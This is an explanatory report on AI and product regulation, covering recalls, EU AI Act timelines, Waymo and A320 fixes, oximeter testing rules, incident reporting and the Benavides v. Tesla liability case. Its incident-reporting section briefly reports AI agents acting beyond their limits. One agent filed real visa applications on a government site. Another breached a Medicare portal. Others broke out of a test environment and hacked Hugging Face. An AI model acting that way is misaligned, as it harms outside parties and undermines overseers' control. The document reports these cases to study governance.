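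The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could destroy evidence of the cause. This matters for software because a quick fix may erase the version that caused the harm. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The European Commission's *Article 20* page describes a related duty that differs for compliant and non-compliant systems. A provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The text does not list those remedies for the second case, so authorities may need to issue an order under Article 82 to make a reluctant provider do more than investigate and inform them.

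Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already has its own system for reporting injuries. The maker of the bedside monitor would therefore report a monitored patient's death through the device system.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, created an odd sequence. According to the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including the chapter that contains Articles 73, 79 and 82. But the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements start later:

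| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 73, 79 and 82 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 20 and the high-risk requirements, for the Act's listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 82 is therefore in force, but authorities will find it hard to use before the later dates. It covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act, and no high-risk requirements apply yet. Until then, authorities have to rely mainly on older product-safety laws.

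Some systems may stay outside Article 82 for longer. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The maker can keep selling new units of the same model, so if the monitor first went on sale in July 2028, identical monitors could be sold in 2030 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. A company might delay a safety improvement if it feared that the redesign would count as a significant change. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

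### Choosing a measure

Someone who has decided that a compliant system is too dangerous to leave alone has several choices, listed here from mildest to most severe:

| Measure | For the bedside monitor | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell hospitals that it may misread patients with curved spines | Users can recognise the danger and act on it | The nurse on duty may never see it |
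| Narrower operating conditions | Use it only on patients without curved spines | The danger is limited to an identifiable group or place | Staff may forget the limit |
| Software update | Show "no reading" when the chest moves unevenly | The maker knows the cause and has tested a correction | The update may bring a new fault |
| Suspension | Switch off every monitor until the maker finds the cause | The harm is severe and the cause is unclear | Every patient loses the alarm |
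| Withdrawal | Remove it from the market | No correction would make it safer than the alternatives | It is slow and costly to reverse |

These measures can be combined. Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions by keeping them off freeways until an update to their response to closed lanes was ready. The hospital could likewise stop using the monitor on patients with curved spines the same afternoon, then wait for new software.

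A warning costs little and can be issued quickly, but it leaves the fault in place and relies on people who may already be overworked. In 2021, the FDA warned patients and doctors that skin pigmentation could affect pulse oximeter readings. A doctor who knows this can order a blood test, but cannot tell from the screen which readings are wrong.

Suspending or withdrawing a product can do more harm than the defect if people replace it with something worse. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. In autumn 2025, the cars were driving roughly two million miles a week. At that rate, if human drivers had taken over all of those miles for four weeks, they would have had about 25 more injury-causing crashes, while the school-bus fault had caused no known collisions.

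The estimate of 25 extra crashes over four weeks is probably too high, since some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. A narrower restriction would also have led to far fewer extra crashes. If Waymo had kept its cars away from school-bus routes at the start and end of the school day, and this had removed 5 per cent of their miles, the expected number over the same period would have been about one.

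Airlines could replace the Boeing 737 MAX with other airliners that were already extremely safe, or cancel flights, so grounding it cost money but was unlikely to cause deaths. This and the FAA's own estimate of about 15 more fatal crashes made a strong case for suspending the MAX before the second crash.

Even if a system has a good average safety record, the company still has reason to correct a dangerous behaviour. The record is a reason to keep the correction narrow, and the company can usually fix one behaviour without losing the rest of the system's benefit.

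### How much testing would have found the school-bus fault

A regulator deciding whether to trust a fix needs to know how much testing would reveal the fault if it were still there. Figures from Waymo's first school-bus recall allow a rough estimate. The cars drove two million miles a week and received 12 citations over roughly seven weeks, or about 14 million miles. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

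If the fault appears at random at this rate, the chance of seeing it at least once in *m* million miles is 1 − e^(−12*m*/14):

| Miles of testing | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 35% |
| 1 million | 58% |
| 2 million | 82% |
| 3.5 million | 95% |

The whole fleet could drive 3.5 million miles in less than two weeks, but only by exposing the public to the new software. A hundred test cars each driving 200 miles a day would need almost six months. Few companies would wait that long for every software release.

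The figure is uncertain. Twelve is a small number, so random variation alone could plausibly put the distance needed anywhere from two to seven million miles. Citations also miss violations that nobody reported. If only one violation in five led to a citation, testers who noticed every violation would need about 700,000 miles.

Miles are a poor measure here because a car can drive thousands of them without meeting a stopped school bus. Encounters with school buses would be a better measure. If a car met one every 10,000 miles, the 14 million miles would include 1,400 encounters, and the fault would appear in about one in 117 of them. Testers would need only about 350 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and they could stage those, with long waits, on a closed track or in a simulator.

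Counting encounters also makes it easier to judge a fix. Waymo reported in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. But schools close for much of the summer, so many of the miles driven in that period provide little evidence about how its cars behave around school buses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fix had cut the assumed rate by 90 per cent, Waymo would need about 3,500 encounters in a row without a violation.

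### The Airbus A320 recall

A recall can move quickly through a large aircraft fleet. On 30 October 2025, an A320 operating JetBlue flight 1230 briefly pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. Airbus traced the problem to a flight-control computer. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The weakness came from a software update, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026).

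EASA issued an emergency directive the same day as Airbus's announcement, and the FAA followed. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) reports that airlines had until just after midnight on Sunday 30 November to complete the work, and that affected aircraft could not fly again until it was done. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) put the number of affected jets at about 6,000, more than half of the A320 family in service.

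The airlines could act so quickly because most did not have to wait for new software. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) explains that the fix essentially reversed the recent update and took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. Aircraft that already had a sound version of the computer kept flying. Airlines also keep records of the equipment on each aircraft, and regulators can ground an aircraft until its owner has done the work.

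The weekend deadline came after four weeks of analysis, so the recall was much faster than the investigation. Reverting to an earlier version helps only if an update introduced the fault. It would not have helped the 737 MAX, whose dangerous software was part of the original certified design.

One event in a fleet of thousands was reasonable grounds for such a drastic order because a loss of control could kill everyone on board, and the correction took most airlines a few hours per aircraft. When a fix is that quick and the possible harm is that large, a regulator has little reason to wait for a second event.

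### Withdrawing an AI model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user without asking them to do anything. Car and aircraft makers cannot reach all their customers so easily. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing its release.

The same arrangement spreads a fault to everyone at once. Half of the A320 family kept flying because those aircraft did not need the fix, but a fault in a popular AI model may affect every user. If the model were withdrawn, the hospitals, programmers and schools that depend on it would all lose it at the same time. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing a new version to a small share of users first and keeping the previous version ready.

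Correcting a model can also introduce new faults. Waymo could reverse the order of two rules, but a developer that retrains a model to refuse one kind of request may change its answers to many others, so it has to repeat its other tests. A filter that blocks certain requests is quicker to add and affects less of the model's behaviour, though users may find ways around it. Restoring an older version brings back any security weakness that the newer one had corrected.

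Developers cannot recall released weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can remove its download page, ask other sites to remove theirs and publish a corrected version, but the old copies will keep working. The most important decision about such a model therefore comes before release.

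Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that either a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk can lead to such a request, so even a compliant model can be subject to one. The Act allows fines for developers that ignore these requests. But a developer that has released its model's weights cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so it could comply fully and thousands of copies could remain in use.

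The Digital Omnibus acknowledges the problem in one area. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. If people get around those safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source. This suggests that lawmakers do not expect the developer of a downloadable model to take measures it cannot carry out.

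The Omnibus also makes the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of many systems whose maker built the underlying model. The office receives incident reports about these systems and has the powers of a national authority, which appear to include those under Article 82. Before it withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the authority in each country affected.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

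The United States has no equivalent of Article 82 for AI models, but in June 2026 its government used another law to similar effect. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, presumably because it could not quickly identify which users were American.

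The government did not publish its order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, officials were worried about ways to get around the models' safety controls. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

The dispute was about the breadth of the power as well as its secrecy. The order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security, the department had often used such letters to restrict computer chip sales to particular customers in China. It had never used one to bar every foreign national from a product previously free of export controls.

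Some observers also suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. That suspicion is hard to test without knowing the reasons for the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

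The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the return of access on 1 July as the start of a "fragile truce". The government had meanwhile tried a milder measure with OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

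The episode shows that a government can remove an AI model from the market within a day. If the models had posed an immediate danger, that speed would have been valuable. But nobody outside the government and the company could judge whether the danger justified the order, whether a narrower restriction would have been enough, or whether the new safeguards solved the problem. Article 82 is slower, but it requires a finding of risk and a review by the Commission. Just Security argues that unless the US government adopts broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue more private orders like this one.

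## Revising the specification

After a recall, the next product can still pass the same test and cause the same harm unless someone changes the specification. For the bedside monitor, the company and the regulator could work through seven steps:

1. Preserve the incident as a test case. The company saves the radar signal from the woman's bed, along with the software version and settings. The old software should fail this test by showing 16 breaths a minute. If it passes, the recording has missed whatever caused the error.
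2. Name the assumption that failed. Here, it was that a patient's chest moves in step with breathing. "The monitor was inaccurate" would be too vague to guide a change.
3. Search for other cases of the same type. Broken ribs or a paralysed diaphragm can also make a chest move unevenly, so a rule that mentions only curved spines would leave those patients out.
4. Draft the change. The new rule could set a separate accuracy requirement for patients whose chests move unevenly, or require the monitor to show "no reading" when it detects such movement.
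5. Check the change against the existing rules. If "no reading" sets off an alarm twice an hour at each of 30 beds, nurses will hear one every minute and may start to ignore them.
6. Decide what happens to monitors already in use. The company could update them all, or the regulator could apply the new rule only to new models and require a warning on the old ones.
7. Set a date for review, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the change has failed.

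The fifth step gets harder as rules accumulate. Adding one rule to a list of 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three. Nobody can test every combination in every situation, so engineers might start with rules that control the same action, such as when a car may move. They should repeat the check after software updates, because Waymo's two rules about stopping and blocking traffic caused no known trouble until an update changed the car's predictions.

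A new definition can also cover more than its drafters intend. At a May 2026 meeting on UN rules for automated cars, one expert proposed counting animals as road users, according to minutes included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviour that a car must handle, and the group postponed the decision.

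The review date matters because a revision can have gaps too. US regulators approved price bands for shares in 2012 and had to adjust them after problems in trading one morning in 2015.

### Testing 34 oximeters under four rules

In January 2025, the FDA published a draft replacement for its 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters. The draft proposes testing the devices on at least 150 people and comparing the results between skin tones. In April 2026, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) was still marked "Draft" and "Not for implementation", so the 2013 guidance still applied. Which guidance applies to a newer device depends on whether the FDA has since finalized the draft.

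For *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), researchers tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults while lowering their oxygen levels in a controlled way. At least a quarter of the volunteers had dark skin. The researchers then applied four sets of rules to groups of 24 people:

| Rule | What it limits | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 international standard | Overall error, to 4 points | 28 |
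| 2013 FDA guidance | Overall error, to 3 points | 22 |
| Anticipated international standard | Overall error and the difference between skin tones | 21 |
| Anticipated FDA criteria | Overall error and the difference between skin tones, on the FDA's terms | 1 |

The last two rows are based on what the standards body and the FDA had disclosed when the researchers designed the study, so the counts could differ under the final rules.

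Tightening the limit from four points to three disqualified six oximeters, although the devices had not changed. The right limit depends on how doctors use the reading. An error of four points matters little when a patient's true saturation is 98 per cent, but it matters a great deal at 87 per cent if the doctor gives oxygen only below 90, because a reading of 91 would leave the patient without it.

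The anticipated FDA criteria may reject many devices without the fault that prompted the change. Only 11 of the 34 oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the full range of the test. Given the counts, at least ten oximeters met the 2013 limit, showed no such bias and still failed. Some of them may have had a problem that appears only at certain oxygen levels, which would be a good reason to fail them. But a rule that nearly every device fails does little to help hospitals choose between them.

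### The size of the test group

Eighteen of the 34 oximeters could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers happened to include. More devices passed when the groups had more than 24 volunteers.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a rule says that an oximeter's average error may differ by no more than two points between people with dark and light skin. Oximeter A has a true difference of 1 point and should pass. Oximeter B has a true difference of 2.5 points and should fail. A quarter of the volunteers have dark skin, and the average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the measured difference is then

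1.5 × √(1/*n*_dark + 1/*n*_light),

which is 0.71 points for a group of 24 and 0.28 points for a group of 150.

The regulator could require only that the measured difference be below two points, or it could ask for more certainty by requiring that the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval be below two.

| Requirement | People tested | Chance that A passes | Chance that B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
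| Measured difference below 2 | 24 | 92% | 24% |
| Measured difference below 2 | 150 | More than 99% | 4% |
| Upper confidence limit below 2 | 24 | 29% | Less than 1% |
| Upper confidence limit below 2 | 150 | 94% | Less than 1% |

With 24 volunteers, the bad oximeter passes the first requirement about one time in four, and the good one usually fails the second. Testing 150 people largely solves both problems. If the FDA's criteria require this kind of certainty, the finding that only one of 34 devices passed probably overstates how many would fail in a test of the size the agency has proposed.

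When the test group is small, a company can also improve its chance of passing by repeating the test. If the maker of oximeter B tested it against the first requirement on three separate groups of 24, it would have a 56 per cent chance of passing at least once. A regulator can prevent this by making companies register each test in advance and report every result.

Larger tests cost more, and each volunteer has to give blood from an artery. A stricter rule could also reduce the supply of oximeters. If hospitals could buy only one model in 34, some patients might have no oximeter at all, which could be worse for them than an imperfect one. Keeping the old rule also harms patients, mostly those with dark skin. One compromise would be to apply the new limit to new models and require makers of existing ones to publish the devices' errors by skin tone. According to the study, it is still unknown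 whether either new rule would improve readings in hospitals.

### Fixed tests and safety cases

The oximeter rules are fixed tests. Their great advantage is that every maker faces the same requirement and an outsider can check the result. But a fixed test covers only the problems its writers foresaw, and someone has to rewrite it whenever a new one appears.

A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation 185, the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, on 24 June 2026 and expected it to take effect about a month later, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the drafting group's leaders told the forum that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

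UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a manufacturer must run an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Once the vehicle is on the road, it must record safety data, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting its performance.

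This arrangement works better for hazards that nobody listed. An authority can object to a car that drives past school buses even if no test covers them, because the manufacturer has already promised a competent driver. But people can disagree about what a competent driver would do, so the regulation needs a lot of explanation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises draft guidance and proposed changes to it from the spring. One British proposal clarifies that a car does not disrupt traffic unreasonably just because others have to slow down for it, for instance when it joins a motorway. Another proposal would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of a collision during testing and, if the driving system contributed, show that it had dealt with the problem before approval.

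The drafters left some subjects for later, including remote assistance. That is a serious omission, given that a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The regulation would not have applied to that car, because the United States, although it supported the new rules, does not belong to the agreement under which countries apply UN Regulations. The forum adopted a parallel text for such countries, which have to turn it into national law themselves.

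### Whether developers mark their own work

Critics object that a safety case lets the developer choose the claims, gather the evidence and decide when the argument is finished. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod before one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser caught the problem.

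Defenders of safety cases can reply that fixed tests also depend on the maker's honesty, as the Volkswagen diesel scandal showed. A safety case at least puts the maker's reasoning in writing, so others can challenge it. Under Regulation 185, an outside assessor also runs confirmatory tests. The draft guidance would allow these tests inside the stated operating conditions, at their edge or beyond them.

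The reply is convincing only if the outsiders do more than read the developer's document. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance ties the choice of tests partly to the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor who tests little beyond those scenarios could miss whatever the developer missed. Monitoring has the same problem because the manufacturer collects the data. The authority therefore needs access to the raw records and to independent evidence, such as the violations that Austin's school district documented.

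### Approving changes in advance

AI software may change several times a year, and a full review of each version would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests it will run on each one, and the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

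The maker of the bedside monitor might plan to retrain its software every year on new recordings and release each version only if accuracy does not fall in any listed group of patients. This would speed up improvements that the company can foresee. But if the list leaves out people with curved spines, the software could become less accurate for them with every release while the company followed its approved plan. The plan would be safer if it also required the company to replay every past incident before each release.

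### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act states broad duties, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The standards bodies can revise a standard without an amendment to the Act. Following a standard gives a maker the legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

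In practice, European standards bodies have been slow. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to produce AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The lack of standards was one of the main reasons lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

Another drawback, besides delay, is that much of the expertise comes from the companies that will have to follow the standards, while few patients or bus passengers have time to attend years of technical meetings. A standard can therefore omit the same people that the companies' own tests omit.

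### Who hears about an incident

None of these methods works if the people who write the rules never hear about failures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test of whether an AI model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form, run by Anthropic. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. Anthropic reported them to the government in October. The test was apparently safe only while the practice form worked, and another company's tests may depend on a similar assumption.

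Other reports have been slower or less direct. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. They summarise the main reporting duties for developers of advanced models:

| Place | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
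| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union | Without undue delay |

Short reporting deadlines achieve little if the definition of an incident is too narrow. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition the three states share. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said state law did not require a report of the hack. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, which considered the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether EU rules required a report, because the hack caused no death, injury or serious damage to property.

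GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that developers also report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries and can reveal the same gap. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, was discovered without a collision.

More reports do not guarantee better information, since almost none of the FDA's oximeter reports mentioned skin colour. A good reporting form would record who was affected, what the system was supposed to do and which assumption failed. GovAI also wants rules on what data AI developers must keep, and independent investigations of the more serious cases. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face hack, but according to the brief, the investigation's limited scope left important questions open.

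### Investigations without blame

Aviation keeps accident investigation separate from punishment. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, a person suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's accident report as evidence, although the underlying facts can come from witnesses and other records.

Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA handles the reports instead of the FAA because pilots would be less willing to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

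Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the idea to driverless cars. It creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. A company is therefore safer being open with the inspectors than hiding something, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its report.

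The case for sparing an AI company a penalty is weaker than it is for a pilot who reports a mistake. The pilot was usually on the aircraft and shared the danger, whereas the company may have profited from the decision that caused the harm.

### Candour and liability

A company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible after an injury, since regulators and claimants can use whatever it admits. In October 2026, the White House put pressure on companies through its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which declared that they had to disclose incidents and repair the harm. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

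At a meeting on 12 November, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. As an incentive, companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith would get at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility".

Accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America describes protection for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story based on an official statement, refers to providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's news page, describes relief for AI companies. Protecting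 a bank that reports a break-in is much easier to justify than protecting a developer whose agent broke in, because the bank is the victim and the developer may be responsible.

The recommendation does not change the law by itself, and each agency would have to decide how to apply it. It concerns penalties from regulators, so an injured person could still sue. A 2015 law gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. That protection lasts until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and industry groups want it extended to 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

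GovAI recommends trying out "safe harbour" arrangements that protect companies that report early and candidly. Whether they help would depend on the terms. A company could earn a lower penalty by reporting within days, preserving its logs and correcting the fault, and lose it by leaving out something important. The protection should cover only the report, so that an injured person can still prove the same facts from the company's records. If it also covered the harm, a company could escape the consequences of a dangerous product by reporting it.

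A company may also worry that revising its specification will be taken as an admission of fault. In US federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect in the earlier design. The claimant can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company denies it. Some states are less protective, and California allows such evidence in strict liability cases.

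## Assigning liability under present law

A better specification protects future patients but does not compensate the woman whose breathing the bedside monitor misread. Her family would have to sue, and what they must prove depends on the kind of defect they allege:

| What went wrong | Kind of defect | What the family has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A loose cable | Manufacturing defect | This monitor departed from its intended design |
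| A radar method that fails on uneven chests | Design defect | The design was too dangerous, even though every unit followed it |
| Instructions that covered all adults without exception | Failure to warn | A proper warning would probably have prevented the harm |

In a manufacturing claim, the court checks whether the monitor met its specification. In a design claim, the family argues that the specification itself was dangerous, so proof that the monitor met it does not rebut that claim. A specification gap therefore leads to a design claim, a warning claim or both.

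Software can make manufacturing defects hard to distinguish from design defects, because a coding mistake may depart from the intended design and still appear in every copy. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, the claimants argued that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Beth Bloom, the federal district judge in southern Florida who heard the case, called this argument "specious" in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). She ruled that a manufacturing defect arises in making a particular unit, and that nobody had shown that this car differed from Tesla's intended design. The design and warning claims went to a jury.

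### The Autopilot crash in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

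The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. Tesla argued that this was not a fault, because it had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one.

Tesla's software also let drivers switch on the steering function on two-lane country roads like the one McGee was on, although the manual stated that it was only for highways and limited-access roads. No federal safety standard in 2019 covered systems like Autopilot, so the only specification Tesla could claim to have met was its own design and the industry's guidance.

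### The tests for a design defect

Florida courts use two tests, and a claimant can rely on either or both:

| Test | What the claimant must show | The claimants' case | Tesla's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectation | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use | The name "Autopilot" and Tesla's publicity led drivers to trust it too much | The manual warned drivers, and McGee knew that he had to watch the road |
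| Risk against utility | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous | Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot worked and monitored drivers better | A maker does not have to prevent every kind of misuse |

The first test favours claimants when a product's marketing promises more than its specification does. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. But he accepted that stopping at signs was his job, and did not think statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had influenced his purchase. The test is about the ordinary consumer, so his testimony does not settle it. The test can also be hard to apply to an unfamiliar product, because ordinary people may have no firm idea how safe it should be.

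The second test resembles a formula for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that detecting uneven chest movement would add $20 to the cost of each bedside monitor, and that without this feature one monitor in 5,000 would contribute to a death during its working life. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, P × L is $2,000 for each monitor, or 100 times the cost. The company could reply that the feature would cause false alarms and distract nurses from other patients. B would then be much more than $20.

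*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, describes three alternatives that the claimants in *Benavides* proposed. The alternatives differ in strength.

Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads seems the most reasonable option. The software already applied a lower speed limit off the highway, which suggests that it could distinguish between types of road. The claimants' experts testified that General Motors had restricted its Super Cruise system in this way before the crash. The NTSB had also recommended in 2017 that makers limit such systems to the conditions for which they designed them, but Tesla did not respond.

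The case for better driver monitoring rests mainly on McGee's record. In the three months he owned the car, it locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got the system back by stopping, shifting into park and driving off again. Tesla recorded all this, which makes it hard to call his misuse unforeseeable. One of the claimants' experts suggested disabling the steering function for a week after three lockouts.

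Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane is the weakest of the three. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped here. The Chamber adds that such a system might brake for hazards that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions. If it prevented 40 serious crashes a year but caused 30, it would prevent only ten on balance, and a careful engineer might wait for better sensors.

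Even a good alternative design does not help claimants unless it would probably have prevented the injury. Drivers also drop phones in cars without Autopilot, and the claimants' experts conceded that McGee could have crashed without it. One of them, Mary Cummings, believed that Autopilot had made him complacent but knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Bloom ruled that the claimants needed evidence that Autopilot was probably a substantial factor, even if it was not the only or main cause, and she left that question to the jury.

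McGee had never read the manual, which under Florida law normally defeats a claim that its warnings were inadequate. But the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, which the claimants argued made the warnings hard to find. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed that argument to go to the jury. It also held that the car's display messages did not settle the matter in Tesla's favour. They were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not that they could die if they didn't.

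### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the damages against the company as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the claimants. Claims Journal reports that in February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict because the evidence "more than supported" it.

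Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has made arguments to the court that overlap with those behind a failed state bill to limit makers' liability.

Compliance matters most in the dispute over the $200 million in punitive damages. The Chamber argues that Florida law bars such damages against a manufacturer whose product met all applicable industry standards. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Both organisations argue for business interests. Bloom had allowed the claim because, as Fortune quotes her, a jury could find that Tesla acted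 in "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit.

Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award is about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but about 1.5 times the total of roughly $129 million, so whether it exceeds the limit may depend on which figure the judges use.

The appeals court could therefore overturn the punitive damages but leave the finding of a defect in place. Tesla would still owe $42.6 million for a product that it says met the industry's standards.

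### How much weight compliance carries

The leading American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a "whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

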